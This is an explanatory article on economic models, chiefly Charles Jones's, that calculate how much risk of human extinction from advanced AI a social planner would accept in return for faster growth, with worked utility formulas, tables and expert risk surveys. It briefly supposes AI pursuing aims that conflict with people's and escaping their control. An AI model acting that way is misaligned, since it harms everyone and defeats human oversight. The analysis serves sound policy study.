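# Models that weigh AI-driven growth against the risk of human extinction

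## The choice and the tools used to model it

Since 2023, economists have built formal models of whether, and for how long, a society should use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that could make its members far richer but could also kill them all. Measuring both possibilities in units of human welfare lets economists calculate how large a chance of extinction the extra wealth would justify. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who works on long-run growth, formulated the problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and later authors have extended and disputed his formulation.

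The hope of great wealth from AI rests on a standard account of growth, in which living standards rise over the long run because people find new ideas, and the number and quality of researchers limit how fast they find them. AI systems that could do research themselves would lift that limit. US growth has been about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones takes 10% as a generous guess at what AI might deliver. Over 40 years, 2% growth slightly more than doubles incomes, while 10% growth multiplies them more than fifty times. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that output could grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year, once machines can do every economically valuable task.

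The same abilities create the danger, because a system that outperforms people at most tasks might pursue aims that conflict with theirs, and people might be unable to stop it. Growiec and Prettner use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse condition. Jones's models deal only with extinction.

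A single choice determines both growth and extinction risk because, Jones argues, the two probably come together. If AI turns out to be weak, it will neither transform growth nor kill anyone, and there is little to decide. AI is most likely to be lethal in the same scenario where it raises growth fivefold. Safety research might reduce the danger without giving up the growth, but Jones's basic models leave it out.

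### A planner who chooses for everyone

The usual tool for analysing such a choice is a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for the whole society to maximise its expected welfare. To calculate expected welfare, the planner multiplies the welfare of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that life without the AI is worth 100 units of welfare, life with it is worth 125, and extinction is worth zero. Adopting the AI at a 10% risk of extinction gives an expected welfare of 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, which is more than 100, so the planner adopts it. At a 20% risk the two options are equal, and at any higher risk the planner rejects the AI.

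A social planner is useful here because it counts every gain and every loss. A company that builds a dangerous system collects part of the gains but bears almost none of the loss from everyone's death, so its own calculation is a poor guide to what would be good for people in general. Growiec and Prettner use a planner to ask how much existential risk to tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much to pay to avoid that risk.

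No one actually makes the decision that these models assign to a planner. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also expects poorer countries to accept more risk than rich ones, since an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little. The planner's answer is therefore a benchmark, not a forecast of what companies or governments will do, and it does not address who has the right to risk other people's lives.

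Jones acknowledges that adding up individual welfare also makes the planner treat a 10% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case. Many people feel that extinction is much worse. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than the models imply.

### Utility, death and the ceiling

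The planner needs a measure of how good a year of life is. Economists call it flow utility, u(c): the welfare that one person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Jones uses a standard form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

Here log is the natural logarithm, and c = 1 stands for average American consumption today. The parameter γ is the curvature, which determines how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The benefit of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), so when consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2, and an eighth as much if γ = 3.

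When the curvature γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes u(c) = ū − 1/c. As consumption rises, 1/c shrinks towards zero and utility approaches ū. Even a singularity, which economists in this field define as consumption becoming infinite at a finite date, yields only ū a year. With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so it rises slowly but without limit. Much of the disagreement between the models comes from this difference.

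In most economic problems everyone is alive under every option, so adding a constant such as ū to everybody's utility changes nothing, and economists leave it out. When some options end in extinction, the choice depends on the gap in utility between being alive and being dead. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Any value would do, but with this one, ordinary life must have positive utility to be better than death. Without ū it would not, because for γ above 1 the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption, and a planner using that term alone would prefer extinction to any life.

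### What a year of life is worth

Jones chooses ū by looking at how people trade money against the risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they set safety rules.

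Matching the utility function to such figures takes one more definition, the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

To value a year of life, Jones divides the welfare in that year by u′(c), the welfare from one more unit of consumption, which converts it to money. He then divides by c to express the result in years of consumption. He starts from a 40-year-old with about 40 years left. A $10 million value of life, spread evenly over those years, is $250,000 a year. That is 6.25 times average consumption, which is about $40,000 in his calibration, and he rounds it to 6. By this estimate, an average American values a year of life at six times what they consume in it.

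The condition that v(c) equals 6 at today's consumption, c = 1, determines the constant ū. For γ other than 1, putting the utility function into the definition gives v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), which is ū + 1/(1−γ) at c = 1. With γ = 2 the equation is ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7. With γ = 3 it is ū − 0.5 = 6, so ū = 6.5. In the logarithmic case v(c) = ū + log c, and since log 1 = 0, ū = 6.

With those constants, flow utility at higher levels of consumption works out as follows.

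| Consumption, relative to today | γ = 1 (ū = 6) | γ = 2 (ū = 7) | γ = 3 (ū = 6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

All three columns start at 6 because all three fit the same evidence about Americans today. They diverge only at higher incomes, which the evidence doesn't cover. Unlimited wealth would make a year of life one-sixth better than it is now if γ = 2, and one-twelfth better if γ = 3. With logarithmic utility, a year could become twice as good, but consumption would first have to rise about 400-fold.

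The formula also fits poorly at low levels of consumption. With γ = 3, utility reaches zero at about 28% of average American consumption, or roughly $11,000 a year, so the formula rates any life on less than that as worse than death. With γ = 2 the threshold is about $5,700, and with γ = 1 it is about $100. Many people live on less than the first two amounts and plainly do not consider their lives worse than death. These functions describe an average person in a rich country, and it is hard to justify applying one of them to all of humanity.

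The ratio also depends on the $40,000 consumption figure. In the 2025 paper, Jones puts American consumption per person at $56,000 for 2023, and $250,000 is only about 4.5 times that. The models in the following sections mostly use a ratio of 6, though economists dispute both this number and the right curvature.

This way of valuing lives predates the debate over AI. Jones traces it to several earlier works, including Sherwin Rosen's *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988) and *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), which Jones wrote with Robert Hall. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he applied it to technologies that raise living standards but can kill people, and argued that as a society gets richer, it may do best to slow its growth or turn its research towards saving lives. This is because people benefit less from additional consumption as they get richer, while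 they have more to lose by dying. In the formula for v with γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13.

### Discounting, and two kinds of risk

Extinction destroys future years as well as the present one, so the planner has to add up welfare over time. Jones uses the sum

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

taken from today onwards without end. N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, and ρ is the rate at which the planner gives less weight to welfare simply because it comes later. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the ordinary death rate m. Births put more people into the future and so raise its weight, and deaths lower it. The result is a single effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m, which must be above zero or the sum has no finite value.

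If consumption never changed, this endless stream of welfare would be worth 1/r times the present year's welfare, which is 50 years' worth at r = 2% and 100 years' worth at r = 1%. A planner who cares more about the distant future therefore counts extinction as a much greater loss.

The sum includes people not yet born. In his 2025 paper, Jones first counts only the living. He values the average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. He adds a separate term for future generations but sets it to zero in his main calculation. By comparison, with r = 2%, v = 6 and constant consumption, the infinite sum comes to 6 × 50 = 300 years of consumption for each person now alive.

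The models include extinction risk in two forms, which are easy to confuse, especially because Jones writes δ for both. The first is an annual risk, δ, which people face for as long as they use the AI. Their chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). At 1% a year, the chance of extinction reaches 9.5% after ten years, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred. The second is a one-off risk, written p here, which either causes extinction when the AI is adopted or never does. A planner facing an annual risk can stop at any time and so decides how long to use the AI, while one facing a one-off risk decides only whether to adopt it.

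The effect of a "1% risk" depends heavily on whether the risk is taken once or recurs every year. A one-off risk of 1% reduces expected future welfare by 1%. An annual risk that never ends works like an addition to the discount rate. If the discount rate is r and the annual risk is δ, total expected welfare falls from 1/r to 1/(r + δ) times the present year's welfare. With r = 2% and δ = 1%, the total falls by a third.

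### How large experts think the risk is

The models calculate the largest acceptable risk of extinction, which is of little use without a rough estimate of the actual risk. No available estimate measures exactly the risk defined in the models.

The closest recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives this a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The second scenario is the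 relevant one here because the growth models assume AI of about that power. Extinction is the worst case of such a catastrophe, so an expert who gives the catastrophe a 10% probability should give extinction a lower one, perhaps much lower.

Surveys that name extinction usually combine it with permanent loss of control in a single question. The best known is an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It is now old for this field, but the spread of its answers is still useful. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer to one version of the question was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A planner who used the mean would assume about three times the risk of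 one who used the median. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. He thinks they were probably echoing published polls, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

Some researchers at the leading AI companies give higher numbers in public. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate of more than 10%, made after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The researcher was Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, and his estimate was for the next decade, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same work cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated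 slowdown. People who speak out are not a random sample of their profession, so these estimates are better evidence of the range of opinion than of the typical view.

The annual risk that such figures imply in a model depends on the period they cover. The median expert's 10% chance, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.14% a year. Hubinger's lower bound of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% within three years is about 40% a year. Jones begins his first model with an annual risk of 1%, which he describes as made up for illustration. This is close to Hubinger's lower bound and about seven times the median expert's rate.

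## How long to run a risky AI: Jones's first model

In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, running the AI carries a risk of human extinction each year, so the planner has to choose T, the number of years to run it.

### The stopping rule

Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT) and leaves a probability of e^(−δT) that humanity survives. Here g is the growth rate with the AI and δ is the annual risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, ten years of use would multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival.

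Jones simplifies the problem by removing time from it. The planner picks T, and all the growth and risk then arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or everyone lives at the new consumption level c = c0·e^(gT) forever, with no further growth or danger. T measures how intensively society uses the AI, though a summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, suggests thinking of it as years of use.

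Expected welfare is the chance of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

EU(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c0·e^(gT))

Here N is the number of people, and dividing by the discount rate ρ adds up all future years. Extinction adds zero to the sum.

At the best T, running the AI slightly longer neither raises nor lowers expected welfare. Differentiating the formula gives a cost and a benefit of running longer. The cost is δ·u(c), because survival becomes less likely at the rate δ and u(c) is what each person would lose. The benefit is g·c·u′(c), because consumption rises by g·c and each extra unit adds u′(c) to welfare. The same factor, e^(−δT)·N/ρ, multiplies both, so it cancels, and at the best stopping point

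δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ·c·u′(c) turns the left side into the value of a year of life, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), and gives Jones's stopping rule:

v(c\*) = g/δ

The planner should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that means stopping once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. It is worth six today, so for the average person, one more year of use brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption in every future year and a loss equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6%. For γ of 1 or more, a year of life is worth more years of consumption as people get richer, so the loss from each further year of use grows until it reaches 10% and cancels the gain.

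### Why population and discounting drop out

The rule does not depend on the population N or the discount rate ρ, so a planner devoted to the far future would stop at the same point as one who cares mostly about the next few decades. This is because the gain from AI in this model lasts as long as the loss from extinction would. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1% doubles the weight on both the future that extinction would destroy and the extra wealth people would have in that future. Doubling the population doubles both the number of people at risk and the number who gain.

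Tom Houlden points out in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma* (2024) that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, acts like part of the discount rate. It too has no effect on the planner's willingness to use AI, unless AI changes that risk.

Extra population growth caused by the AI does not cancel out. Houlden supposes that population grows at a rate n while the AI is running, perhaps because of better medicine, settlement of other planets or the creation of digital minds. The rule then becomes v(c\*) = g/(δ − n). Population growth of 0.5% a year would make a 2% annual risk count as 1.5%, and if n were larger than δ, the planner would never want to stop. This is because the planner adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so new people can make up for a chance that all existing people die. Many people would reject this trade-off even if they accepted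 the rest of the model.

### Results with 10% growth

With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10. Jones obtained these results for the three curvatures:

| Curvature | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
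| γ = 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises from 6 to 10 when log c rises by 4, which requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long at a 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when 7c − 1 = 10, which requires consumption only 57% above today's.

For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries. The logarithmic planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction to raise living standards about 50-fold. The planner with γ = 2 gives up almost all of that growth to keep the risk at 4%.

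The figures in the table come from the 2023 working paper. In an August 2025 talk summarising the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones again gave 33% for logarithmic utility but "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The working paper's 4% for γ = 2 is a little higher but still far below 33%.

If the annual risk is 2%, none of the three planners starts using the AI, because the ratio g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. For the logarithmic planner, doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best length of use from 40 years to zero. Jones treats this reversal as one of the model's main findings, since he regards both figures as well within the range of reasonable guesses.

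In the model, it is optimal to run the AI only when g/δ is above 6, so with 10% growth δ must be below about 1.7% a year. This threshold is the same for every γ because Jones sets all three utility functions to give v = 6 at today's consumption. For a society at average American consumption, curvature therefore affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start.

The time for which the logarithmic planner runs the AI falls steeply but continuously as the annual risk rises from one of Jones's two examples to the other. The stopping rule simplifies to T = 1/δ − 6/g, where T is the years of use, δ the annual risk and g the growth rate. With 10% growth, this is 1/δ − 60. An annual risk of 1.25% gives 20 years of use and a 22% chance of extinction, 1.5% gives about 7 years and 10%, and 1.6% gives 2.5 years and 4%.

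The threshold also depends on the value of a year of life, which economists know only roughly. In his later work on safety spending, Jones lets the value of a statistical life range from $5 million to $15 million, which would put v between about 3 and 9 and the threshold between 3.3% and 1.1% a year. Jones's 2025 consumption figure lowers v to about 4.5, which makes the threshold 2.2%. The logarithmic planner who refused to start at a 2% risk would then run the AI for about five years, with roughly a 10% chance of extinction.

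### What faster growth changes

The table below keeps the annual risk at 1% and raises growth from 10% to 30%, the top of Growiec and Prettner's range.

| Curvature | Years of use and total risk, g = 10% | Years of use and total risk, g = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years, 33% | 80 years, 55% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 5.0 years, 4.8% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years, 2.4% | 2.6 years, 2.5% |

Under the stopping rule, v now has to reach 30. With γ = 2, this happens when 7c − 1 = 30, which means consumption is 4.4 times today's level. At 30% growth, that takes five years. The planner ends up almost three times as rich as with 10% growth but accepts hardly any more risk.

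The total risk that a planner accepts depends only on the ratio g/δ. At today's starting point, T equals log(c\*)/g, so the exponent δT in the survival probability equals log(c\*) divided by g/δ. For γ = 2, this exponent is largest when g/δ is about 17, which gives a total risk of 5.4%. This is the most that the planner would accept under any combination of growth and annual risk. For γ = 3, the maximum is 2.9%.

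The logarithmic planner has a maximum chance of extinction too, but it is 63%. The exponent is 1 − 6δ/g, which approaches 1 as the annual risk becomes small relative to growth, and 1 − e^(−1) is 63%. Perversely, the safer the AI is in each year of use, the more total risk the planner takes. If the annual risk falls from 1% to 0.5% with growth at 10%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%.

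The numbers for logarithmic utility are hard to take literally. After 80 years of 30% growth, consumption would be 26 billion times today's. In the last of those years, the planner still accepts a 1% chance of human extinction to make people who are already that rich about a third richer. We can't tell from how Americans value money and safety today whether such a gain would be worth anything.

The caution of planners with a higher γ also depends on the assumption that utility has a fixed ceiling, however rich people become. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that a person with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than one with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because of new medicines, foods and electronics. One way to model this is to let the ceiling ū rise as new products arrive. If AI raised the ceiling, even a planner with γ = 2 would accept more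 risk than the table shows.

### Curvature below 1

Jones concentrates on γ of 1 and above, the usual range in macroeconomics. With γ below 1, the stopping rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose that γ = 0.5. Setting v = 6 at today's consumption gives ū = 4, so that

u(c) = 4 + 2√c and v(c) = 2 + 4/√c

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, now falls as people get richer, from 6 today towards 2. With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. This is less than 6, so the first year of use is a loss, as it was for the other planners. But the expected loss from the risk shrinks relative to consumption with each further year, and eventually the gains exceed the losses.

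Leaving out the constant factor N/ρ, expected welfare after T years of use is e^(−0.02T) · (4 + 2e^(0.05T)), which works out as follows.

| Years of use | Chance of survival | Expected welfare (never starting = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 5.98 |
| 5.8 | 89% | 5.94 |
| 11.4 | 80% | 6.00 |
| 50 | 37% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 14% | 40.7 |
| 200 | 2% | 807 |

The condition v = g/δ holds at 5.8 years, but this is the worst time to stop, because expected welfare is at its lowest. The condition holds wherever running the AI slightly longer makes no difference to expected welfare, which can be at a minimum as well as a maximum. After 11.4 years the planner has made up the early loss, and every further year raises expected welfare, even as the chance that anyone survives approaches zero. There is therefore no best stopping time.

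Houlden mentions a well-known gamble with the same structure. A planner is repeatedly offered a bet with a 50% chance of causing extinction and a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare. Each bet raises expected welfare, so a planner who maximises expected welfare accepts every time, which almost certainly leads to extinction.

Unbounded utility makes this possible, because a tiny chance of vast wealth can then outweigh near-certain death. But it is not sufficient, since logarithmic utility is also unbounded and the logarithmic planner still stops. The decision depends on how fast utility grows compared with how fast the chance of survival shrinks. With steady growth, logarithmic utility rises by the same amount every year, while the chance of survival falls by a constant percentage, so the risk eventually outweighs the gain. With γ below 1, utility ends up growing by a constant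 percentage, (1 − γ)g. The planner never wants to stop if this rate is larger than the annual risk δ, as in the example, where the rate is 5% and the risk is 2%.

Some evidence supports values of γ in this range. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari uses estimates of how the value of a statistical life varies with income. In Jones's framework, a 1% rise in income should raise that value by (γ + 1/v)%. The studies Lashkari cites estimate an increase of 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8 when v = 6. A γ of 2 would imply an increase of about 2.2%, more than twice the highest of these estimates.

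This casts some doubt on Jones's more cautious results, because the evidence is of the same kind as that behind v = 6. But it describes people at today's incomes, and the γ = 0.5 planner's behaviour depends on applying the same curvature to people thousands of times richer. Lashkari's figures may not hold at incomes that high.

### Who would accept more risk

People with the same γ want to stop at the same level of consumption, but they start from different levels. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the stopping level is 1.57 times the American average, or about $63,000 a year in Jones's calibration. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would want to run the AI for 11.5 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who consumes $80,000 would not want to start it, because a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to them. With logarithmic utility, only people who consume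 more than about $2.2 million a year would refuse to start it.

Poorer people accept more risk because extra consumption benefits them more. A lower γ also makes people at or above average consumption accept more risk, since the value of extra consumption then falls more slowly. Below the average, a lower γ can make people accept less risk. At $20,000 a year, a person with γ = 2 would start using the AI at any annual risk below 4%, while a person with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would do so only below 1.9%, because with γ = 2 a year of life loses value faster as consumption falls.

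These comparisons assume that AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same chance of death for much less benefit. The formula also fits poorly at low consumption. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life must be worth at least a year's consumption, since people have to be alive to consume. With γ = 2, the formula violates this below about $11,400 a year, so it is least reliable for the people Jones expects to be most willing to gamble.

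### Spreading risk and growth over time

In reality, growth and danger would come year by year. Suppose that while the AI runs, people face an annual risk δ and consumption grows at rate g, and that both stop when the planner switches it off. Running the AI for one more short period brings a small chance, proportional to δ, of losing a future worth u(c)/ρ per person. It also raises consumption for the whole of that future, a gain proportional to g·c·u′(c)/ρ. The discount rate cancels as before, and setting the expected loss equal to the gain gives the same condition, v(c\*) = g/δ. Jones's shortcut therefore doesn't change his results. The logarithmic planner still runs the AI for 40 years, which are now calendar years, and still accepts a 33% risk.

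Houlden also spreads the risk over time, using γ = 1.01 instead of 1, and finds that the best length of use falls from 37 years to 15. The entire drop comes from his assumption that the economy grows at 2% a year without the AI.

Spreading out the risk also makes it possible to calculate the value of running the AI for ever. If everything happened at once, an endless run would mean certain and immediate death. With an annual risk of 2%, extinction is still certain eventually, but it comes after 50 years on average, and people enjoy rising consumption until then. For the planner with γ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 4%, never starting is worth 6/0.04 = 150 units of welfare per person, while running the AI for ever is worth 4/0.06 + 2/0.01 = 267. Running it for ever is better than never starting at any discount rate below 18%, and it is also better than stopping at any later date.

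The assumption that every year of use is equally dangerous matters much more. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead lets the risk depend on the level of technology and on how long society spends at each level. Faster progress can then reduce the total risk, because society passes through each dangerous level more quickly. In Jones's model, faster growth also shortens the time needed to reach any given level of consumption, but the planner responds by choosing a higher level. This is why a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for longer when growth rises to 30%.

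The danger might also come mainly at the beginning, when people first hand control to a system they do not understand. Suppose that the first year carries a 5% risk of extinction and later years carry none. On its own, the first year is not worth the risk, because the expected loss is 5% × 6 = 30% of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10%. Yet with logarithmic utility and 10% growth, a planner who ran the AI for T years would be better off if 0.95 × (6 + 0.1T) were greater than 6, which is true once T passes about 3.2. The yearly comparison behind the stopping rule therefore gives the wrong answer in this case, and the planner has to weigh the whole risk against the whole gain, as in Jones's second model.

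## The largest acceptable one-off risk: Jones's second model

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. With probability p, adoption kills everyone immediately. Otherwise the danger is over and consumption grows faster forever. The cut-off risk p\* is the largest p at which adopting the AI is still better than refusing it.

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) calls this the Oppenheimer question, after a scene in the film *Oppenheimer*. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicists check whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they conclude that the chance is very small. Jones asks how small such a chance would have to be for 10% growth to justify it.

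### The welfare formula and the cut-off

To compare the two options, the planner needs to know the total welfare of an endless future in which consumption grows at a steady rate g. Let consumption per person start at 1. After t years it is e^(gt), and the utility function from the first section gives each person

ū + e^(−(γ−1)gt)/(1−γ)

The planner multiplies this by e^(−rt), where r is the effective discount rate, and adds up all future years. The constant ū adds up to ū/r. The second term starts at 1/(1−γ) and, after discounting, shrinks at the rate r + (γ−1)g, so its sum is the starting value divided by that rate. Total welfare, per person alive today, is therefore

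U(g) = ū/r + [1/(1−γ)] · 1/(r + (γ−1)g)

For γ above 1, ū/r is the welfare of a future in which everyone lives at the utility ceiling from today onwards. The second term is negative and measures the shortfall from that ceiling while people are still getting richer. Faster growth cannot raise the ceiling, so it can only reduce this shortfall.

Refusing the AI gives U(g0), where g0 is growth without it. Adopting it gives (1 − p) · U(g_AI), because extinction adds zero. The two are equal when p is

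p\* = 1 − U(g0)/U(g_AI)

In other words, the cut-off is the gain from AI as a share of the total welfare that people would have with it.

Jones assumes an effective discount rate of 2% and a rise in growth from 2% to 10%. With γ = 2, ū is 7, so the ceiling term is 7/0.02 = 350 with or without the AI. The shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without the AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. Welfare is therefore 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, and

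p\* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

At a 3% risk of extinction, adopting the AI gives an expected welfare of 331.4, compared with 325 without it, so the planner adopts it. At a 10% risk, adopting it gives only 307.5, so the planner refuses.

Jones repeats the calculation for two other curvatures. The last column below converts the gain from AI into years of life at today's standard of living, each worth 6 units of welfare.

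| Curvature | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Cut-off risk p\* | Gain, in years of life today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35% | 31 |
| γ = 2 | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% | 2.8 |
| γ = 3 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% | 1.0 |

The value of 1.01 is used to approximate logarithmic utility because the formula divides by zero at γ = 1. With exactly logarithmic utility, total welfare is ū/r + g/r², which is 350 without the AI and 550 with it, so the cut-off is 36%.

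In the San Francisco talk, Jones gives cut-offs of 2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3 for the same gamble. The working paper's formula and parameters give 4.9% and 1.9%, so the talk's lower figures presumably depend on different assumptions. Both sets of cut-offs are much lower than in the logarithmic case.

### No yearly risk to guess

The cut-offs are similar to the 33%, 4% and 2% from the first model, but those figures depended on an assumed annual risk of 1%. The second model does not depend on such an assumption, because it produces a threshold that people can compare with their own estimate of the danger.

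Treating the risk as one-off also suits the available evidence, since surveys usually ask for a single overall probability. A planner with γ = 2 who trusted the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be almost exactly at the cut-off, and one who trusted the 16.2% mean would reject the AI. The near-logarithmic planner would adopt it on either figure. The survey question only loosely matches the model, though, because it also covered permanent loss of control and did not ask about a single moment of adoption.

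The cut-offs still depend on how much a year of life is worth. With γ = 2, the cut-off rises to 8.7% if a year of life is worth three years of consumption instead of six, and falls to 3.4% if it is worth nine. With logarithmic utility, the cut-offs are 50% and 29%. Across this range, the cut-off depends more on the curvature of utility than on the value of a year of life.

### Why the same growth justifies such different risks

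All the planners in the table expect the same growth and start from a utility of 6, but they disagree about how much good the extra consumption does, and when. The next table shows how much more utility a person gets in a given year if growth has been 10% instead of 2%.

| Years from now | Consumption without AI and with it (today = 1) | Extra utility, γ = 1 | Extra utility, γ = 2 | Extra utility, γ = 3 |
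|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 and 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 2.7 and 148 | 4.0 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 7.4 and 22,026 | 8.0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

With γ = 2, the advantage peaks after about 20 years and then shrinks, because by then people with the AI are close to the ceiling on well-being and people without it are slowly catching up. A century from now, someone with 22,026 times today's consumption is only 2% better off than someone with 7.4 times. The planner won't accept much risk for the AI because most of the improvement in well-being would eventually happen without it.

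With logarithmic utility, the advantage keeps growing because each year of faster growth adds the same amount of utility as the last. Discounting outweighs this only slowly. Half of the logarithmic planner's gain comes more than 84 years from now, when people would be consuming over 4,000 times as much as today. With γ = 2, half of the gain comes within about 26 years, by which time they would be consuming 14 times as much as today. The 35% cut-off, like the first model's logarithmic results, therefore depends heavily on incomes far higher than any we have evidence about.

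The formula breaks down if the curvature γ is below 0.8. Utility under 10% growth then rises faster than the 2% discount rate reduces it, so total welfare with the AI is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. The income studies that Lashkari cites imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, but Jones restricts this model to γ above 1, which rules out the problem by assumption.

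Jones told the San Francisco audience that he would never take the one-in-three chance of killing everyone that the logarithmic case allows, and concluded that his preferences are not logarithmic. That is a reasonable inference, but it uses a judgement about acceptable risk to choose the curvature, so someone who picks γ = 2 for this reason can't then cite the 4.9% cut-off as independent support for caution. His reluctance could also come from something else, such as a belief that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths.

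The working paper presents the models as a way to see which assumptions most affect how much risk is acceptable. According to SIEPR, Jones cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

### What the planner cannot do

The planner has fewer options here than in the first model, where a planner with γ = 2 could run the AI for four and a half years and then switch it off. Survivors in the second model would have no reason to switch it off, because all the danger comes at the start, but the planner cannot accept a smaller gain in return for a smaller risk. Suppose that the full AI carries a 6% risk, while a limited version would raise growth to 5% at a risk of 1%. With γ = 2, the limited version has an expected welfare of 332, but a planner who is offered only the full version refuses it and gets 325.

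The planner also learns nothing before choosing. A planner who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15% has to act on the average, 8%. With γ = 2, this planner refuses the AI, even though it would be well worth adopting if the risk were 1%. A test that could tell the two cases apart would be valuable, but the model has no stage at which to run one.

The planner also cannot make the AI safer. Jones acknowledges that investing in safety may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay adoption while the risk is falling. He argues that once the risk can't be reduced any further, calculations like these apply to the risk that remains.

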